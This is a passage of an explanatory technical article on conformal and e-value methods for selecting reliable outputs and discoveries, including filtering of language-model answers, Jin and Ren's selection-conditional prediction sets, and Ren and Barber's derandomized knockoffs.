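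Fewer than a third of GPT-4's short biographies were entirely correct. The filter raised this share to about 80% by removing around half of the claims. From a biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy, it removed the birth date and an award nomination but kept the account of his career. On questions from Google searches, it raised the share of correct answers by about 15 percentage points and removed a quarter of the claims. Mohri and Hashimoto labelled only 50 answers per dataset by hand and used half of them for calibration, so the share of correct answers varied between random splits, with a standard deviation of about nine percentage points.

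Claim filtering counts an answer with no claims left as correct, which matters most for short answers. Suppose each answer contains one claim and the filter deletes 80% of the answers. If half of the remaining answers are wrong, only 10% of all prompts have a wrong answer, so the method meets a 90% guarantee. But a user who relies on the remaining answers is wrong half the time. Conformal alignment avoids this problem in large batches because it measures errors as a share of the selected answers. Gui and colleagues also object that removing claims can make answers vague. Filtering is a better fit for long factual texts, where a partial answer is still useful.

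| Method | What the user receives | What the guarantee limits | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal alignment | Some of the outputs, unchanged | The average share of bad outputs among those selected | Large batches, with people available to handle the rest |
| Conformal language modeling | A set of candidates for each prompt | The chance that a set has no good candidate | Tasks where candidates are easy to check |
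| Conformal factuality | Outputs without their doubtful claims | The chance that an output still contains a false claim | Long factual answers |

### Successors and newer models

More recent work has improved the answer sets. *Conf-Gen* (2026) produces shorter sets than Quach and colleagues' method at most target levels on TriviaQA, and needs fewer calls to the language model. *SConU* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds a test that flags questions whose uncertainty appears to differ from that of the calibration data.

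*COIN* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2025), one of the methods that compete directly with conformal alignment, chooses one fixed cut-off on an uncertainty score. For each possible cut-off, it counts the errors among the accepted calibration answers and computes an upper bound on the true error rate that holds with 95% confidence. It then uses the most permissive cut-off whose bound stays within the target. COIN needs no trained predictor, and its cut-off can be applied to a single question as it arrives. The confidence level also limits the risk of reusing an unlucky calibration set for many batches.

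The COIN paper reports much higher power for its method than for conformal alignment. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, COIN had a power of 0.85 and conformal alignment had 0.49, using Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and a 15% error target. But the paper counted power as zero in every run where the error rate on the test set exceeded the target. Conformal alignment controls only the average error rate, so many runs can exceed the target. If it found 90% of the good answers but exceeded the target in half of the runs, this scoring would give it a power of 0.45. COIN builds in a safety margin, so the scoring lowers its power less. The comparison therefore doesn't establish which method finds more good answers at the same average error rate.

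Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, also use confidence bounds to set a cut-off. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) proposes a lighter procedure. Its guarantee is asymptotic, so it may not hold exactly with a small calibration set.

Kotte's tests show that such bounds can be hard to meet. The tests covered six models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, Gemma-3 and Ministral families, on tasks that included question answering and extracting names from text. At error targets of 20% or less, the most successful of three bounds certified a cut-off in only 80 of 716 configurations, mainly because the models made too many errors. On TriviaQA, five of the models were wrong 44% of the time on average, so a 10% target would require withholding at least 38% of the answers.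 However, Kotte counted only exact matches as correct, so some of those errors may be right answers in a different form.

These models are also well behind the strongest ones of late 2026. A stronger model makes fewer errors, which lowers the share of answers that any method must withhold. If its error rate is below the target, the user can accept every answer. On harder tasks, the method's usefulness depends largely on whether the remaining errors vary from sample to sample. If a model gives the same wrong answer in all 20 samples, measures of agreement will rank that answer among the most trustworthy. To stay within the target, the method might then have to withhold most of the good answers too.

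## Ren's related methods for selected predictions and repeatable discoveries

Conformal alignment bounds the share of bad outputs among those it selects. It doesn't give a range for the quality of each selected output, and a different random split of the reference data can change the selection. Ren has worked on similar problems outside foundation models, with Ying Jin on prediction sets for selected cases and with Rina Foygel Barber on making a randomised selection repeatable.

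### Prediction sets for cases already selected

A drug company that has chosen 20 molecules for testing may want a range for how strongly each one binds to its target. Jin and Ren (2024), in *Confidence on the Focal*, construct such ranges with selection-conditional coverage:

P(the set contains the true outcome | the rule selected the case) ≥ 1 − α

Ordinary conformal sets have only marginal coverage, which was of little use for the HIV shortlist. Their width depends on the errors of all calibration cases, but the selected cases may have larger errors than the rest. For example, a molecule may reach the top of a list partly because the model overestimates it.

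Jin and Ren's method, joint Mondrian conformal inference (JOMI), keeps only the calibration cases that could have taken the selected case's place. To test a calibration case, the user swaps it with the selected case in the new batch and reruns the selection rule. If the rule now selects the calibration case, that case joins the reference set. The user then applies split conformal prediction using only the reference set for calibration.

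To see why this works, we can pool the n calibration cases with one new case, giving n + 1 complete records with no mark to show which is new. Before selection, each record is equally likely to be the new case. Once we learn that the rule selected the new case, we can discard every record that the rule would not have selected if it had been the new case. The remaining records are still equally likely to be the new one. They are the selected case and its reference set, so the selected case's error is equally likely to hold any rank among their errors. The argument needs exchangeable data and a rule that ignores the order of the calibration cases, but the rule can otherwise be as complicated as the user likes.

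For a rule that selects the K new cases with the highest predictions, the user doesn't have to rerun anything. A calibration case enters the reference set exactly when its prediction is above the highest prediction among the unselected new cases, so all K selected cases share one reference set. Each reference case has a nonconformity score, which measures how badly the true outcome fits the prediction, such as the absolute error. If there are 19 reference cases and the user wants 90% coverage, the rank is 0.9 × 20 = 18, so the prediction set contains every outcome whose score would be at most the 18th smallest of the 19. With nine reference cases, the user needs the largest score. With fewer than nine, the required rank exceeds the number of scores, and the prediction set is unbounded.

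Strict selection can therefore make the sets useless. A company with 500 calibration molecules that follows up the top 1% of its library will have only about five reference cases.

Some rules also use the calibration outcomes, and then the swap requires the selected case's unknown outcome. JOMI handles this by trying every possible value. For conformal selection, Jin and Ren show that two reference sets are enough, one for outcomes above the threshold and one for the rest. Conformal alignment selects outputs in this way, so a hospital could in principle give each selected X-ray report a range for how many of its 14 labels match the radiologist's.

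### Tests on drugs and intensive-care patients

Jin and Ren used the HIV data again, training a model on 20% of the molecules and dividing the rest equally between calibration and test. They then selected the molecules with the highest or lowest predicted activity, in lists of 20 to 15,000. Over 1,000 runs, ordinary conformal sets missed the true value too often for the molecules with the lowest predictions and were too conservative for those with the highest. With a different nonconformity score, the pattern reversed. Widening all the sets would therefore make them needlessly wide for some selections, and a user may not know which. JOMI's coverage was valid for every list length, and a randomised version that removes rounding matched the target exactly.

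They also tested selection under a budget, using data on how strongly drugs bind to proteins and made-up development costs. An optimisation program chose the set of drug-protein pairs with the highest total predicted binding within the budget. Ordinary intervals for these pairs missed the true value far more often than they should have, while JOMI's longer intervals reached the stated coverage.

The health data recorded how long patients stayed in intensive care. Each of 500 runs used 3,000 patients for calibration and 2,000 as new cases. In one test, Jin and Ren selected patients whose ordinary interval was at most five days wide, as a hospital might if it trusted only the most precise predictions. These intervals missed the true stay too often. Intervals that ended before six days also missed it too often, at least when the stated coverage was high. JOMI corrected both problems. A narrow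 interval is thus weak evidence that a prediction is reliable, since some intervals are narrow only because the model's error estimate is too low.

### The false coverage rate

An older measure of error for selected cases is the false coverage rate (FCR), which Benjamini and Yekutieli introduced in 2005:

FCR = E[ selected cases whose sets miss the truth / max(1, all selected cases) ]

Like FDR control, FCR control guarantees little about a single case. With one new case, any ordinary 90% set keeps the FCR at or below 10%, even if the set misses every time the rule selects the case.

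Selection-conditional coverage does not guarantee a low FCR either. Suppose a rule selects both of two cases 60% of the time, and each one alone 20% of the time. The prediction sets always contain the truth when the rule selects both cases, and never when it selects only one. Each case then has 0.6/0.8 = 75% coverage when selected, but the FCR is 40% rather than 25%. JOMI can prevent this with a stricter swap test, which also requires the number of selected cases to stay the same. Coverage then holds for each number of selected cases separately, and Jin and Ren prove that this keeps the FCR at or below α. When K is fixed, the ordinary swap test is enough.

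### Why knockoff discoveries vary between runs

Ren's work with Barber is about selecting variables. A virologist may have data on hundreds of mutations and want to know which ones help predict drug resistance once all the others are known. The knockoff filter, which Barber and Candès published in 2015, uses artificial controls to find them. For each variable, a computer draws a knockoff, a random copy that imitates the variable's correlations with the others. The computer doesn't use the resistance data to draw the copy, so the copy has no information about resistance beyond what the real variables provide.

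The analyst then fits one model, such as a lasso regression, to the real variables and knockoffs together. For each variable, W is the absolute size of its coefficient minus that of its knockoff's coefficient. An irrelevant variable is as likely to lose to its knockoff as to beat it, so the variables with W at or below −t show roughly how many irrelevant ones have W at or above t. The filter finds the smallest cut-off t for which

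(1 + variables with W ≤ −t) / (variables with W ≥ t) ≤ α

and selects the variables with W at or above it. The estimated FDR in conformal alignment has the same form, with unaligned calibration outputs in place of variables that lose to their knockoffs. Modern versions of the filter work with any model of the response, but the analyst must know the joint distribution of the explanatory variables at least approximately.

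A second run on the same data draws new knockoffs. A borderline variable may score higher than one knockoff copy and lower than the next, and the cut-off also changes, so two laboratories with identical data and code can report different discoveries. In earlier work, Ren, Yuting Wei and Candès repeated the filter many times and kept the variables that appeared in a large enough share of runs. This let them bound the expected number of false discoveries, but not the FDR.

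### Averaging e-values

Ren and Barber (2022), in *Derandomized knockoffs*, restored FDR control by giving each run a weight. They did this with e-values. An e-value is a non-negative measure of evidence whose expected value is at most one when the null hypothesis is true, so it reaches 1/α with probability at most α. With p variables and a cut-off of T in a particular run, each selected variable gets the value

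e = p / (1 + variables with W ≤ −T)

and every other variable gets zero. Strictly speaking, these numbers meet a weaker condition than the definition. The expected values for all irrelevant variables add up to at most p, but an individual one may exceed one. The FDR proof needs only the total.

The analyst averages each variable's e-values over all runs, then applies e-BH, Ruodu Wang and Aaditya Ramdas's version of BH for e-values. This procedure finds the largest k for which at least k variables have e-values of p/(αk) or more, and selects those variables.

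Suppose there are 200 variables, and every run selects 40 of them while one variable has W ≤ −T. Each selected variable gets an e-value of 200/2 = 100. If 35 variables are selected in every run, their average e-value is also 100. Another 20 variables fill the remaining five places equally often, so each is selected in a quarter of the runs and has an average of 25. At a 10% target, selecting 35 variables requires each to have an average e-value of at least 200/(0.1 × 35), or about 57, and selecting 55 requires about 36. The procedure therefore selects the 35 stable variables and drops the other 20.

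The individual runs in this example meet a 5% target, since 2/40 = 0.05. If they met only the 10% target, with three variables at or below −T, the stable variables would have e-values of 200/4 = 50. That is less than 57, so e-BH would select nothing. Ren and Barber recommend running each filter at half the final target, which worked well throughout their simulations.

The proof of FDR control is short. If the final list has k variables, each wrong pick adds 1/k to the share of errors. A selected variable's e-value is at least p/(αk), so 1/k is at most α/p times that e-value. Adding up the wrong picks gives

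share of errors ≤ (α/p) × (sum of the e-values of all irrelevant variables)

The expected sum is at most p, so the FDR is at most α. Averaging preserves this bound because the expected value of an average is the average of the expected values. This holds even though the runs use the same data and may be strongly dependent. An average of valid p-values, however, need not be a valid p-value. Ren and Barber note that laboratories could also pool runs that use different kinds of knockoffs or different measures of importance.

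### Simulations and HIV drug resistance

In their main simulations, Ren and Barber generated datasets of 1,000 samples. One design had 800 variables, of which 80 mattered, and another had 600, of which 50 mattered. They compared the average of 50 knockoff runs with a single run at the same 10% FDR target. They repeated each method 20 times on each of 100 datasets. Averaging greatly reduced the variation between repetitions on the same data. Its power was similar to that of a single run when the signals were reasonably strong and lower when they were weak. Both methods kept the FDR below 10%, the averaged version well below.

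They then tested which of 219 mutations affect HIV's resistance to the drug lopinavir, using 1,840 virus samples. They repeated each method 50 times, with 100 knockoff runs in each repetition of the averaged version. The averaged version selected nearly every mutation in either almost all repetitions or almost none, while the original filter selected many mutations in only some repetitions.

| | Original knockoffs | Averaged knockoffs |
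|---|---|---|
| Average number of discoveries | 77.0 | 63.5 |
| Mutations selected in at least half of the repetitions | 74 | 63 |
| Of these, listed in a Stanford database of resistance mutations | 39 | 38 |

Averaging removed 11 mutations from the list of frequent discoveries, and only one of those 11 was in the database. This suggests that most of the removed mutations were false discoveries, but the database is an imperfect check. It also lacks 25 (40%) of the 63 mutations that the averaged version selected. Either some real effects are missing from the database or the error rate was far above the 10% target.

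The results are repeatable only in the sense that a new set of knockoffs produces nearly the same list. A false association that is strong in one dataset can appear in every run, so the method does not replace collecting new data.

The e-BH procedure is often too cautious. Its proof is tight only when every e-value is zero or exactly at the limit. A single knockoff run comes close to this, but averaging spreads the e-values out. In the example above, the stable variables have e-values of 100 when 57 would be enough, and the proof does not use the difference. This helps explain why the simulated FDR was so far below the target and why weak signals were lost. Ren and Barber leave a sharper bound as an open question. Ren has since worked on the problem with Junu Lee in "Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration", which Ren's *Publication* page lists under 2024.

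### Changing the analysis along the way

Conformal selection requires the user to fix the predictor and the data split in advance. Gui, Jin, Nair and Ren (2025) relax this requirement with adaptive conformal selection (ACS). ACS starts with the labelled and new cases in one pool and removes them one at a time, beginning with the least promising. After each removal, it estimates the FDR among the remaining new cases from the number of bad labelled cases still in the pool. It stops when the estimate reaches the target and selects the new cases that remain.

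The analyst may change the order of removal at any point, for example by refitting the predictor to labelled cases that have left the pool. The analyst can see the features of every case still in the pool and knows which are good labelled cases, but not which of the others are new and which are bad labelled cases. The order of removal therefore can't favour bad new cases over bad labelled ones, and the two remain exchangeable. As the pool shrinks, the ratio of the number of bad new cases to one plus the number of bad labelled cases does not rise on average, so the analyst can't gain an unfair advantage by choosing when to stop. The FDR stays at or below α for any sample size.

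Gui and colleagues repeated the question-answering and X-ray tests of conformal alignment with 1,000 new outputs and between 100 and 1,000 labelled ones. ACS controlled the FDR and found more good outputs than conformal selection, especially when labels were scarce. Power rose further when the predictor also learned from experts' labels for outputs that ACS had already rejected. A hospital could obtain such labels from radiologists who write their own reports to replace the rejected ones, but it would have to wait for those labels before completing the selection.

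ACS can also serve aims other than power. On data about molecules that bind to cell receptors, Gui and colleagues changed the order of removal to favour variety. The selected molecules were less alike than those chosen by conformal selection.

### Graded errors

Conformal alignment counts an X-ray report with 11 matching labels as just as bad as a report with none. Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, allow the error to be any number L between 0 and 1, such as the fraction of labels that are wrong. Ren is not an author. Their method, SCoRE, constructs a risk-adjusted e-value E for each new case, which satisfies

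E[ L × E ] ≤ 1

where the outer E stands for expected value. A large e-value is thus evidence that the error is small. Applying e-BH to these e-values keeps the average error per accepted case at or below α in expectation. The proof is the one for knockoffs with L in place of a yes-or-no error, and if L can only be 0 or 1, the guarantee is the FDR.

SCoRE can instead limit the expected error from a single decision, counting a rejected case as zero error. Suppose a user has 99 calibration reports and a limit of 0.05. The user adds up the errors of all calibration reports whose predicted risk is no higher than the new report's. If they total 3.5, the estimate is (1 + 3.5)/100 = 0.045, which is below the limit, so the user accepts the report. For a batch of m reports, this rule keeps the expected total error at or below 0.05m. It suits a user with a fixed limit on total error, but if few reports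 are accepted, those few may be poor.

Graded errors also make the target harder to interpret. An average error of 0.1 could mean that every accepted report has a tenth of its labels wrong, or that one report in ten is entirely wrong and the rest are correct. A hospital that cares more about the second case should choose an error measure that penalises large mistakes more heavily.

### Choosing the error level afterwards

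With BH, the user must fix the target FDR before seeing the results. E-values allow some freedom here, which comes from Wang and Ramdas's e-BH and is not specific to Ren's work. The bound on the share of errors in the knockoff proof holds for every α at once, provided that the e-values themselves don't depend on α. An analyst can therefore look at the e-values, choose a level, and still have the guarantee

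E[ share of errors / chosen level ] ≤ 1

In the example with 200 variables, the analyst could report the 35 stable variables at a level of 6%, or all 55 variables at 15%. With a single knockoff run, the analyst wouldn't have this choice. All the selected variables would have the same e-value, so a stricter level might remove all of them and a looser level would add none.

The guarantee is that the ratio of the error share to the chosen level is at most one on average. An error share of 10% gives a ratio of 2 if the analyst chose a level of 5%, and 0.5 if the analyst chose 20%. This is weaker than controlling the FDR at the reported level, because among the datasets for which an analyst chose 5%, the average error share may still be higher than 5%.
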